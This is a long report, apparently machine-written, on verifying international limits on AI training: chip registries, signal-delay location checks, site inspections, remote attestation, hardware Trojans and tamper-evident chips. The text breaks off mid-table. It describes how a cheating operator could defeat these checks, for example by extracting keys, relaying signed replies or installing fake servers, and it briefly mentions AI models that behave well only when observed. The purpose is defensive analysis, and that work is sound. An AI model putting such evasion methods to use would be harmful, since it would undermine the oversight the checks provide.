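# Does verifying limits on AI training need alignment researchers or security engineers?

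## What verifying a training limit involves, and which skills are being compared

Compute verification means finding out what AI chips are doing without relying on their operator's word. Its main proposed use is to enforce limits on AI training between parties who distrust each other, somewhat as inspectors have long done with nuclear material. No two states have agreed on such a limit so far, but a small research field is working out how they could check one. Anyone considering joining or hiring for that field has to decide what expertise it needs.

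Interpretability researchers study what goes on inside trained AI models. Their work is part of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. An interpretability researcher who comes to believe that development of the most capable models should halt for a time might consider working on verification, since a halt that nobody can check seems unlikely to last. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), which surveys the available methods, came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute after it had made a similar move from alignment to governance. How much of the researcher's knowledge would be useful depends on what the job consists of. So does whether the right choice is between alignment researchers and security engineers, as people tend to put it.

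### Chips, training runs and inference

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers, its weights, together with a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets the numbers. The chips run the model on a batch of examples, measure the error, work out for every weight which small change would reduce that error, and shift all the weights accordingly. In its simplest form the step is

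w′ = w − η∇L(w)

where w stands for the old weights, w′ for the new ones, L for the error on the batch, ∇L for the gradient (the direction in which the error grows fastest) and η for the size of the step. One such shift is an optimiser update, and a training run is a chain of thousands or millions of them. Inference is the use of the finished model: the weights stay as they are and only the inputs change, as when a chatbot answers a question.

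*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) distinguishes data-centre AI chips, such as NVIDIA's H100 or Google's TPU, from gaming cards by the speed of their connections to other chips. Training needs fast connections because a large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so each chip holds a piece of the model and must exchange results with the others at every update. Inference needs far less of this communication. The verifier's basic difficulty is that the same chips can run training, inference and climate simulations. Training a useful model and training one for crime also use the same hardware, and differ at most in their code and data.

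A limit on training can take several forms. The simplest caps the total number of arithmetic operations in a run, because that number roughly tracks how capable the model will be. In his worked examples, Shavit assumes an H100 performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ a day. At that rate, an illustrative run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 116,000 chip-days, equivalent to 317 chips for a year or 10,000 chips for less than twelve days. Real runs take longer, since no operator keeps every chip fully busy, but the owner of 10,000 chips could in principle fit the run into about 3 per cent of a year's capacity. A verifier who had accounted for 95 per cent of those chips' work that year might therefore miss it.

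### Why rivals would want a limit they can check

Suppose two governments both think the next generation of models is dangerous and would prefer that nobody train it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a government that stops alone gains little, because it may face the same hazards from the other's systems while having weakened its own industry. Shavit describes the same problem among companies, which may test less thoroughly because they cannot see whether their competitors are being equally careful. Verification helps only a government that would stop if it could be sure the other had stopped too.

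Letting the other side's inspectors look at everything would settle the matter, and no one would agree to it. Model weights, training data and algorithms are among the most valuable secrets an AI company or a state has. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, places his hopes in computations that run on private data and reveal only the result, so that a verifier sees "compliant" or "not compliant" and nothing else. Recent AI chips already support a commercial technology of this sort, confidential computing, which isolates a computation from the owner of the machine. Harack thinks it good enough for ordinary commercial models but warns that its designers did not build it to withstand the great powers. (His own background runs through international relations, semiconductor physics and a decade of software engineering, a mixture that fits neither of the two professions in the usual question.)

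It is uncertain whether governments will ask for any of this, so someone who enters the field now is preparing for an agreement that may not come. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected at most a mechanism for notifying each other of incidents. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, where they suggest that the two countries might find more to agree on if they had means of verification. Leading figures from the major AI developers also asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for pacing automated AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification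 is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo is a hardware engineering firm that builds such tools, so it has an interest in there being demand for them.

### Where the field came from

The technical discussion goes back to an April 2019 workshop in San Francisco, which led to the report *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020). The report examines how AI developers could support their claims with evidence that outsiders can assess. Several of its ten recommendations concern security and hardware. One is that industry and academia develop security features for AI chips. Another is that at least one laboratory account in great detail for the computing power behind a single project, with help from computer systems researchers. This second proposal contains the basic idea of compute verification, which is that an auditor who finds that an organisation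 has more computing power than it reported using can ask what the rest was used for. An appendix on arms control adds that hardware is easier to govern than data or code, because chips are physical objects that can be counted and tracked, and each performs a finite and known number of operations per second.

Amodo summarises this report as a call to apply expertise in computer security, hardware and cryptography. That is fair to much of the report, which observes that machine learning on protected data required skills a typical AI developer did not have. But the summary leaves out another of the ten recommendations, which asks developers and funders to support interpretability research, with a focus on risk assessment and auditing. So Brundage and colleagues did see a role for the researcher in the example. However, they were considering every kind of claim a developer might make, including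 claims about fairness and privacy, and a limit on training is much more specific.

Three years later, Shavit, then at Harvard University, narrowed the problem to verifying one claim, that nobody has carried out a forbidden large training run, and proposed a system in three parts. Chips keep occasional traces of the weights in their memory; operators keep training records that explain those traces; and governments track chips through the supply chain so that nobody can build up a secret stock. The verifier examines the model itself only at the end, when checking whether the run followed the rule, for instance by looking at the training data or running agreed benchmarks. Nearly all the unsolved work in this design is in hardware, protocols and supply-chain tracking.

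### The four things a verifier has to establish

In a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker and colleagues set out goals for verification, which they adapted from a framework of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the body that inspects civilian nuclear programmes. The operator (the party that runs the chips) first declares which large clusters it owns and what they ran, with technical measures protecting its secrets. The verifier must then establish four things.

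- 1A: the declared work is what the chips really did. An operator fails here if it reports a month of chatbot service when the chips spent that month training a model.
- 1B: the declared work complies with the rule. An operator may report honestly and still be in breach, say because the training data contained prohibited biological sequences, and hope that the verifier doesn't notice.
- 2A: the known chips did no large-scale work beyond what the operator declared. The twelve hidden days in the calculation above would be a violation of this kind, if the operator had reported the chips as idle.
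- 2B: there are no hidden chips, whether in an undeclared corner of a known data centre or at a site of their own.

If all four hold, a large violation is ruled out. The paper acknowledges a small gap in this argument. An operator could split a forbidden run evenly between known and hidden chips, so that neither half counts as large. The remedy is to look for smaller violations than the rule requires, for example by setting the threshold in each category at half the limit.

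*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a proposal for recording what passes between a data centre and the outside world, uses this scheme to place its contribution under 1A and 2A, and leaves hidden chips out of scope. It also describes AI verification as a research agenda that has only recently emerged, so any firm statement about what the field needs warrants caution.

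For someone choosing a speciality, the value of a skill depends on which of the scheme's four goals is weakest at the time, as well as on how hard each one is. An operator who wants to cheat will pick the goal at which discovery is least likely, so the chance of catching it is roughly the lowest of the four chances, not their average. Suppose a verifier would detect 90 per cent of violations of 1A, 1B and 2A but only 30 per cent of hidden clusters. The chance of catching a cheater would then be about 30 per cent, and even a large improvement in judging declared models would not change that. Baker and colleagues note that a cheater may take a riskier route for practical reasons, and that small violations spread over several goals complicate the calculation.

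### An operator who cheats only when it can get away with it

These goals are hard to meet because the operator may try to evade verification. Shavit models the operator as a "covert adversary", a term from cryptography. Such an operator may gain from breaking the rule, but will try only if it can still appear compliant. It won't expel the inspectors or announce that it has left the agreement. Shavit treats a refusal to cooperate as an indication of guilt, as financial auditors would, so the verifier only has to detect violations disguised as compliance.

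A rough calculation, which is not Shavit's own, shows what this assumption buys. Let G be what the operator gains from a violation that stays secret, L what it loses if the verifier exposes it, and p the probability of exposure. Cheating pays only if

(1 − p)G > pL, or equivalently p < G/(G + L).

If an operator would gain as much from secret success as it would lose from exposure, a 50 per cent chance of exposure is enough to deter it. Shavit's examples aim for 90 per cent, which deters every operator except one that would gain more than nine times as much from secret success as it would lose from exposure. That is probably enough for a company facing fines and prosecution, but it may not be for a government that expects a decisive military advantage from the next model. Better detection can only partly solve this, because the government's loss from exposure depends on how other states would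 respond. Baker and colleagues cover the detection of violations and largely leave aside the response. They note that nuclear non-proliferation divides the work in the same way, with the International Atomic Energy Agency verifying and mostly referring apparent breaches to states for enforcement.

The verifier must also assume that the operator is competent. Shavit wants the system to withstand government hacking groups that use sophisticated attacks on hardware, software and the supply chain, and Scher and Thiergart likewise assume that well-resourced states will try to subvert verification. A method that correctly sorts honest workloads in a laboratory therefore still has to pass a harder test, against operators who are trying to defeat it.

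Some of this may be familiar to alignment researchers. Those who study deception in AI systems test whether a model behaves well only when it is being observed, and a covert adversary is much the same idea applied to an organisation. The habit of asking how things would look if the subject were gaming the test is useful in both settings. But a researcher studying a suspect model usually has its weights and can rerun it as often as she likes, whereas in verification the suspect owns the machines, keeps its code secret, and employs engineers who can take a chip apart.

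### Four bodies of skill and a test for choosing between them

The two professions in the usual question cover only part of this. At least four bodies of skill bear on the goals.

Alignment research includes interpretability, the study of deception, and much of the work on testing models for dangerous tendencies. Security engineering is the design of hardware, networks, protocols and sites to withstand deliberate attacks, and in this report it includes applied cryptography. Security engineers would build a chip that signs truthful reports about itself, or an enclosure that shows when someone has opened it.

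Machine-learning systems engineering is knowledge of how models run on chips, including the small programs called kernels that do the arithmetic, the number formats, the grouping of requests into batches, and the software that serves a model to users. Shavit notes that if an operator performs the same sequence of training updates twice, the results gradually drift apart because of hardware noise. A verifier comparing two results needs to know how much drift this noise can cause in order to set a tolerance that catches cheating without flagging honest operators.

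The last set of skills is measurement and inspection, which covers the sensors, signal analysis and on-site checks used by physicists and arms-control inspectors. The open problems listed by Baker and colleagues include designing analog sensors for AI data centres and predicting the physical traces, such as power use, that a declared workload should leave. Predicting those traces requires expertise in both the workload and the measuring equipment.

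Machine-learning systems engineering and measurement and inspection, the last two skills, are easily overlooked. Alignment researchers and security engineers both have recognisable communities with an interest in AI risk. Both groups tend to overlook systems engineering, since an alignment researcher reaches the chip through software libraries that hide its workings, and a security engineer can often protect a computation without knowing what it computes. Measurement and inspection is the work of laboratories and treaty organisations that most people in computing never meet. Baker and colleagues sort their open problems into hardware, computer science and machine learning, and organisational matters, and they interviewed 18 experts from computer security, hardware, machine learning, AI policy and international relations. Neither list includes alignment as a heading, but this is only weak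 evidence that alignment researchers aren't needed, because Baker and colleagues set aside the question of which rules and model evaluations would reduce the danger, and alignment researchers would probably be needed to answer it.

Nearly any technical knowledge is of some use in nearly any of these tasks, so the skills are better compared by whether a step would fail without them. When inspectors count the chips at a declared site, the count is useless unless someone on the team can tell a genuine serial number from a copied one, but nobody needs to know how language models represent the truth of a sentence. The skills needed for Goal 1B depend on the rule. Verifying a rule that forbids runs above a certain number of operations takes only arithmetic once the declaration has been confirmed, but a verifier without alignment expertise could not judge compliance with a rule against models that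 would deceive their overseers. A complete halt on large runs, which the researcher in the example wants, is closer to the first kind of rule.

"Fail" has to mean failure against the covert adversary, since almost any method works against an honest operator. The test applies to knowledge rather than job titles. An interpretability researcher has usually spent years running models on the chips in question, and what she has learned from that about memory, batching and numerical error counts as machine-learning systems engineering.

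## Finding the chips and inspecting the sites

A verifier has to know where chips are before it can check what they are doing. It can track them from the factory or search for the buildings that house them. Scher and Thiergart favour tracking, because only a few firms make the chips and because several data centres can increasingly act as one, so no single building need look suspicious. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and finds that most of the effort goes into supervising chips the verifier already knows about. Less goes into preventing new chips from escaping supervision or finding existing chips that are hidden, which matters because a cheater will exploit the weakest part of an agreement.

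### From the factory to the rack

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all the advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Three companies make the memory, and only ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at these few plants could record every new chip in a registry. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests that an entry might hold the chip's serial number, buyer and installation site.

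A registry goes out of date as soon as someone resells a chip, so auditors also need a chain of custody, a series of documents tracing each chip from manufacturer to data centre. They can test it by picking chips at random and checking the documents for each. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe how this could work for US export controls, where most of the practical experience lies so far. The auditor checks the export licence, invoice, carrier's tracking data and warehouse's receiving log against each other for mismatched names or quantities. They rate these checks as having low effectiveness, because smugglers can forge documents and hide the real buyer behind obscure companies. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Grunewald described the usual route, in which a shell company in Malaysia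 or another third country imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. A shipment may contain a handful of chips or 10,000. Customs investigators and forensic accountants can do the work of catching these shipments without knowing how neural networks learn.

Chips already in use present a harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research organisation Epoch AI, which put the world's stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million of them to their owners. Some of the rest belong to smaller known firms, but hundreds of thousands, possibly millions, have no known owner. Manufacturers and intelligence services presumably know more than the public, but an agreement signed now would still start from declarations of existing stock that nobody could fully check.

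### Measuring distance by signal delay

Once a chip is in the registry, the verifier can check from time to time that it is still where it should be. IAPS prefers to do this by timing a message rather than by satellite positioning. It reports that equipment costing about $200 can fake a satellite signal, and reception indoors is unreliable. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh challenge. The chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the landmark measures how long the exchange took.

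Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, the figure that the forum post *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* uses, against 300 km in empty space. The message has to travel out and back, so for a round trip of t milliseconds the distance d must satisfy

d ≤ 200 × t / 2 kilometres.

A 10 ms round trip puts the chip within 1,000 km of the landmark. If the landmark is in Singapore and the registry lists the chip in Malaysia, a 10 ms reply rules out Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, but not Sumatra. Hainan is nearly 2,000 km away, so a reply from there over fibre would take at least about 20 ms. Each landmark gives a circle around itself, and the chip must lie where all the circles overlap. IAPS puts the precision of such methods at between 10 and 1,000 km, which is often enough to identify a country but not a building.

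A slow reply proves very little, because a congested line, an indirect cable route or the operator may have delayed it. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) calls round-trip time "one-sided evidence" for this reason. In its tests, 167 landmarks placed an older NVIDIA chip within 270 km of its declared site and rejected all 11 decoys. The tests placed a newer chip within 44 km. But the method assumes a cooperative host, so these figures show how precise the check can be and are little evidence of how well it would work against a state.

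A cheating state would try to make a distant chip look near. IAPS warns that private fibre, free of congestion and detours, carries messages faster than the ordinary internet. That would mislead a verifier who had estimated distances from typical internet speeds, but not one who used the physical limit for glass. Radio links are faster still, at almost 300 km per millisecond, so a verifier who wants a limit that no engineer can beat has to assume that a 10 ms round trip could mean a distance of up to 1,500 km. Each millisecond the chip spends preparing its answer also adds 100 km, at fibre speed, to the radius within which it could be. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a security layer that signs the message and returns it as soon as possible, which would help reduce this delay.

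The check locates the key rather than the chip, so if someone extracts the key, a cheap computer in Malaysia can respond to the landmark while the chip works in China. Scher and Thiergart consider this the main security problem with the method. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes recognising a chip by physical peculiarities of its hardware instead, and reports up to 100 per cent correct re-identification, though only in small-scale tests. The chip must also be switched on and reachable. A chip that does not respond may be in a crate, broken, or running in a data centre with no outside connection, and inspectors can find out which only by visiting.

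All of this is network and security engineering, down to the choice of landmarks.

### Location checks in 2026

NVIDIA has built its own location feature. According to a company official cited in TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, the software would estimate a chip's position from communication delays to servers run by NVIDIA, and customers could choose whether to install it. The resulting service, Fleet Intelligence, is now generally available. In its technical introduction, NVIDIA presents the service mainly as a tool for fleet owners, with a program on each machine that reports inventory, power, temperature and faults. The service also runs a daily check, signed by the chip, that nobody has altered the chip's configuration. This check works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, not on the older Hopper generation, which includes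 the H100.

On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the Fleet Intelligence software. The announcement gives no starting date and no details of how the software will determine where chips are. Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 chips so far, about one for every 200 in Epoch AI's count.

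A legal requirement is close in the United States but not yet in force. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that in early December 2026 the last senator whose consent was needed agreed to put the Chip Security Act into the annual defence bill. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad, but this would not necessarily lead to signal-delay checks. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee passed in March treats such checks as one option among several, alongside periodic site audits, and gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement.

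These measures would transfer only partly to a treaty. Enforcing export controls requires showing that American chips are not in China, whereas a treaty between the United States and China would have to account for chips in both countries, including Chinese-made ones. China would be unlikely to accept landmarks and keys controlled by an American company. Its cybersecurity regulator has already questioned NVIDIA about whether location features could serve as back doors, according to TRT World. Both sides would have to inspect and trust the equipment, which makes the security engineering much harder than for export controls.

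### Looking for undeclared data centres

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if tracking of new chips worked perfectly, the verifier would need to search for hidden sites only once, when the agreement began. But they also conclude that this search is the first part of verification to fail as the computing power needed for a violation falls. Analysts recognise a data centre from above mainly by its cooling equipment, and can confirm what they see with building permits, company documents and power consumption. Epoch AI did this with public sources and found sites that house 15 per cent of the world's frontier chips, although it looked only for large sites.

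Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect sites only above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-class chips. At Shavit's assumed speed, a site of that size could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, thirty times the illustrative run of 10²⁵. The 317 chips that could finish that smaller run in a year would draw only about a third of a megawatt, as many ordinary buildings do. The 10-megawatt estimate also assumes that the operator hasn't tried to hide the site, for example by putting the chips inside a working factory that already has heavy power lines and cooling towers. For a training limit anywhere near 10²⁵ operations, satellite images can support other evidence but can't be the main way to find sites.

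The analysts who do this work know imagery, power grids and construction, but someone who understands AI training has to tell them what size of site to look for.

### Visiting declared sites

Site visits could be modeled on nuclear inspections. In a process called design information verification, a state gives the International Atomic Energy Agency the design of each nuclear facility, and inspectors check whether the building matches the drawings, starting during construction and returning over the facility's life. The inspectors use what they learn to decide where to put their instruments and to determine whether material could leave by an undeclared route.

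In a data centre, the same exercise would cover the floor plan, power supply, cooling and network cables. If the operator declares 10,000 chips drawing about 10 megawatts but the site has a 20-megawatt supply, an electrical engineer would notice the mismatch. A network engineer would notice a fibre cable that leaves the building but isn't on any drawing. The operator would need to explain either one.

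Then the inspectors count. In the procedure that Avellar and Grunewald set out, the operator first submits an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks and the names of everyone who will accompany the visit. The inspectors compare the totals with their own records and examine a random sample of chips. If a fraction f of the declared chips is missing or fake, a sample of n chips will include at least one of them with probability

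1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 500 of the 10,000 chips at a site are fakes, inspectors who check a sample of 45 have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one. This assumes that they choose the sample themselves and can recognise a fake.

Inspectors may find it difficult to tell a real server from a fake. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, non-working replicas with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers stood in for servers that had already left, and one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check credentials against a list, look for tampering on the labels and test whether the equipment works. Rehman objects to the word "periodic"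 in the Chip Security Act because an operator with notice can move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. It could also borrow chips from another site to fill gaps, so inspectors should compare serial numbers across sites and, ideally, visit several at once.

The host will worry about what inspectors learn. They might see trade secrets in the layout of the network or the cooling, though not a model's weights, and a device they plug in could copy data. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with a similar worry through "managed access", which lets a host cover sensitive equipment and log off computers before inspectors come in. Covering a server does not help if inspectors have to find out whether it works. The host could instead disconnect the sampled servers, erase them and run a test program that both sides have examined. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking the host to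 return randomly chosen chips at short notice, which they rate as highly effective. The verifier can then examine the chips in its own laboratory, and the host has less need to admit inspectors. Video tours are cheaper than visits, but Avellar and Grunewald rate them as only moderately effective, partly because an operator could use AI to generate the footage.

### Whistleblowers and intelligence services

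A hidden cluster needs people to build and run it, and some of them may talk. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence as three separate layers of verification, each of which could produce evidence on all four goals. Whistleblowing and interviews need no new technology. In May 2026 the US Senate unanimously approved a bill to create a dedicated programme that rewards reports of chip smuggling, though the House still had to agree (NTD, *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling*, 2026).

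Whether insiders report a violation depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. If each of 50 insiders independently had a 2 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 64 per cent. With ten insiders it would be 18 per cent, so small sites, which need few people, are harder to detect this way. A state can also choose its staff for loyalty and frighten the rest, so the true figures may be much lower. Intelligence services can tap communications or recruit sources without the other side's consent. But Baker and colleagues note that outsiders find such evidence hard to verify, and a government that protects its sources may be unable to convince anyone else.

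Knowledge of machine learning starts to be useful here. An interviewer who has trained large models can ask an engineer what went wrong in last month's run and notice when the answer doesn't fit the declared work. She can also tell whether an anonymous tip describes a forbidden training run or a large but permitted inference service. An alignment researcher who has worked at an AI company could do this well, as could most engineers from the same company. Conducting the interview and protecting the person interviewed require other training.

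### How small a cluster still matters

The clearest need for machine-learning expertise comes from a question that the other steps take as given: how few chips are worth finding? For a run of C operations lasting T seconds, on chips that can perform R operations a second and spend a fraction u of that speed on useful work, the number of chips is

N = C / (R × u × T).

With C at 10²⁵, R at 10¹⁵, T at one year and u at 40 per cent, N is about 800. It is hard to estimate u, especially if the operator divides the chips among several sites. Scher and Thiergart expect that a ban on large runs would encourage operators to do this, and that clusters of, for example, 5,000 chips might train a model together. Eight sites of 100 chips would be enough for the 10²⁵ run if dividing the work caused no loss of efficiency. Each site would draw about 100 kilowatts, less than many supermarkets.

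Dividing the training among sites makes the chips less productive, because the sites must exchange their updates over links far slower than those inside a data centre. If that halved the useful work each chip did, the operator would need 1,600 chips instead of 800. Whether the loss is a tenth or nine-tenths depends on how often the sites must synchronise, how far they can compress what they send and how much worse the model learns as a result. Machine-learning systems engineers study these questions, and their answers change as distributed training methods improve. Better algorithms also reduce C, the number of operations needed for a given capability. An exemption for small clusters that was safe when the parties signed could therefore become a loophole a few years later. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to uses of thousands of chips over several months, so a threshold of 800 chips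 would already be hard to enforce under it.

Nuclear inspectors work with a comparable figure, the "significant quantity", which is 8 kg for plutonium. Physicists can expect that number to hold because plutonium doesn't become more efficient. The equivalent for chips would need regular revision, and each revision would change how many chips inspectors have to test. Suppose the figure is 800 missing chips at a site of 10,000, and fakes have taken their place. Testing a sample of 28 gives a 90 per cent chance of finding a fake. If progress in training brings the figure down to 100, inspectors have to test about 230 for the same chance. An interpretability researcher who has run training jobs could learn to estimate how many missing chips matter.

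## Getting evidence that the operator cannot forge

Finding a chip in its declared rack does not show what it has been computing. The operator can hand over logs, but it owns the machines that wrote them and could have edited them. A verifier therefore wants evidence that the operator can't alter unnoticed. One possible source is the chip itself, which can sign statements about its own software. Another is a device on the cables that connect the data centre to the outside world. The chip is closer to the computation, but a verifier who relies on it has to trust whoever designed and made it.

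### How a chip attests to its software

The location checks described earlier use a simple form of attestation, in which a chip signs a challenge to prove that it holds a certain key. Remote attestation adds a statement about the software the chip is running. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes NVIDIA's H100 as having the necessary parts. The exchange has five steps.

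1. During manufacture, the maker fuses a private key into the chip. It also issues a certificate, signed with its own key, stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip. Anyone can check the chip's signatures with the public key, but it is no help in forging them.
2. When the chip starts, it computes a hash of the software it loads. A hash is a number of fixed length, often 256 bits, that serves as a fingerprint. Changing one character of the software changes the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to write different software with the same hash.
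3. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
4. The chip signs the hash and the nonce together and sends them back.
5. The verifier checks the signature against the certificate, the certificate against the maker's public key, and the nonce against the one it sent. It then compares the hash with a reference value for the approved software.

Suppose an operator saves an honest reply in January and then installs altered firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip, in February. The saved reply contains January's nonce, so the verifier rejects it. The operator can't write a new reply without the private key, and the chip will report the altered firmware's hash as long as the code that computes the hash is intact. Secure boot protects that code. The chip starts from a small program in memory that nobody can rewrite. This program checks the maker's signature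 on the next program before running it, and each program does the same for the one after it, up to the operating system.

Baker and colleagues consider how an operator could cheat even if every signature is genuine. The operator could run approved firmware during the check and replace it afterwards. To detect this, a counter in the chip could advance whenever the chip runs without properly signed firmware, or the verifier could send challenges at random times and demand quick answers. The operator could also delete some of a chip's signed records of its work. If each chip keeps a secure count of its records, a verifier who receives 411 when the count is 412 knows that one is missing.

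A hash identifies a program without revealing what it does. Under Baker and colleagues' proposal, the operator declares whether a job is training or inference and where in memory the weights and data are, and trusted system software checks the declaration. An operator could mislabel trained weights as harmless output, so the check has to look for features that are hard to disguise, such as the way chips combine their updates during training. Cryptographers can ensure the record is authentic, but someone who knows how training jobs run has to design the check.

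### Trusted execution environments

Attestation also lets two parties run a test without showing each other what they put into it. They use confidential computing, which runs the test in an isolated part of the processor called a trusted execution environment. The verifier supplies a test, the operator supplies a model, and both encrypt their contributions so that only a program they have examined in advance can read them. The processor attests that it is running that program and signs the result. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with the AI developer Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

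Two points from Ansari support Harack's doubt that the technology would withstand a great power. Its designers generally don't promise protection against sophisticated physical attacks, and an attacker can infer protected information from the power a processor draws. The technology has also failed against much weaker attackers. Baker and colleagues recount that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that held a high certification. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 across its own and AMD's products for confidential computing and related functions. There has been some progress. Hobbyists used to break into iPhones routinely, but iPhones are now much harder to crack.

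Ansari also points out that confidential computing on AI chips did not support jobs that run on several chips at once, which would rule out attesting to any large training run. But the sources for this describe NVIDIA's Hopper chips, and NVIDIA had said it would add such support in the next generation, so the limit may no longer hold.

### Trusting the maker and the factory

Every attestation depends on the maker's key. A dishonest maker could certify keys that exist only in software, which would let an ordinary computer pass as an approved chip. The maker can normally also sign firmware updates, so it could approve firmware that misreports its own hash. As with location checks, this is a far bigger obstacle for a treaty than for export controls, because the United States would not trust Huawei's key and China would not trust NVIDIA's.

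Baker and colleagues suggest that the parties revoke the maker's signing authority and produce the reference hashes together, by simulating the start-up of a compliant system. Neither measure helps if the circuits themselves are compromised. Most chip designers use an outside factory, and *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) describes how such a factory could secretly alter the design. A hardware backdoor, or Trojan, is a small hidden circuit that stays inactive until an attacker triggers it. In 2016 researchers demonstrated a Trojan called A2, which a factory could add to a processor's finished layout to give an attacker a lasting foothold in the software running on it.

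Analysts can look for such circuits by stripping a chip layer by layer ("delayering"), scanning each layer with an electron microscope and comparing the images with the design. This destroys the chip, so they can examine only a sample. If the factory altered every chip, examining one is enough, provided that the analysts recognise the alteration. If it altered one chip in ten, a sample of 22 would have a 90 per cent chance of including an altered one. Modern chips can have up to 100 layers, but Baker and colleagues point out that a laboratory could save time by stripping many copies at once, each to a different layer. If the designer is also under suspicion, a perfect match between chip and design proves little, because the backdoor may be in the design.

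*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks and countermeasures from design to manufacturing and finds that no single technique provides sufficient protection. The attacks include malicious circuit blocks bought from outside suppliers, changes to the impurities that determine how silicon conducts, and swapping one piece of silicon for another during packaging. A scan that shows only the wiring could miss altered impurities, and even a thorough check of silicon leaving the factory would miss a later swap. The paper recommends combining several defences, with the strictest checks for the chips whose compromise would do the most damage. It also recommends that neutral bodies carry out verification, partly because manufacturers are reluctant to open their processes to outsiders.

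A chip maker usually can't fix a circuit flaw found after the chips are installed the way it would fix a software bug. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Preventing such flaws is a job for chip designers, failure-analysis laboratories and cryptographers.

### Tamper-proof and tamper-evident hardware

Even an honestly made chip spends years in the operator's possession, which gives the operator time to tamper with it. A tamper-proof device would withstand every attempt to open or alter it. An attacker may succeed in opening or altering a tamper-evident device, but will leave traces that an inspector can find, like a broken seal on a medicine bottle.

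Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the right standard for a treaty, and compares it to the assurance that nuclear inspectors provide. The argument depends on what different attackers can do. Companies that want to avoid fees or reporting would mostly attack the software, and existing defences such as secure boot can in principle stop them. Well-funded groups outside government could use commercial equipment to extract a key by measuring power use, or to disturb the voltage as the chip checks a licence. States could rewire individual circuits with an ion beam, but doing this to thousands of chips would be too expensive even for them. Ansari thinks states are more dangerous earlier in the supply chain, where one change to a design or a factory process could compromise a whole production run.

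Tamper evidence also deters a covert adversary, who won't break a seal if an inspector is likely to notice. But the inspector has to be able to reach the chip, which isn't possible in a hidden cluster. Baker and colleagues discuss "compliance-locked" chips, which block forbidden work, as a possible answer to hidden clusters. Those chips would have to be tamper-proof, since their owner could tamper with them undisturbed, and tamper-proofing still faces major technical problems.

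Ammann and Dalrymple aim for this higher standard in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*. They propose adding a "guarantee processor" to each AI chip. The processor would check claims about the chip's use and could also enforce limits. An enclosure around the hardware would detect intrusion, erase the secret keys and disable the chip. They estimate that a team of hardware and software experts could get the technology ready for industry to adopt through a three-year programme costing about $30 million. Ansari is more cautious, reporting that the developers of this approach expect early versions to compromise on security and expect high physical security to take several years.

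*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading many small security blocks across the chip instead of guarding a single processor. Each block controls an essential part of the circuitry and shuts it down without a valid licence. The chip generates the nonce in this scheme, so the operator can't reuse an old licence. Ansari estimates that each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use only 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion. But Ansari thinks that budget looks tight once each block also has defences against power measurement and voltage attacks.

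### Which mechanisms are ready

Ansari's taxonomy covers 20 hardware-level mechanisms. Seven monitor chips, six verify claims about chips and seven enforce limits. Ansari rates each mechanism's readiness on a four-point scale, sometimes giving two ratings when an easy version and a demanding one differ.

| Readiness | Examples from the taxonomy |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Physical inspection, cloud billing records, coarse power monitoring, export controls |
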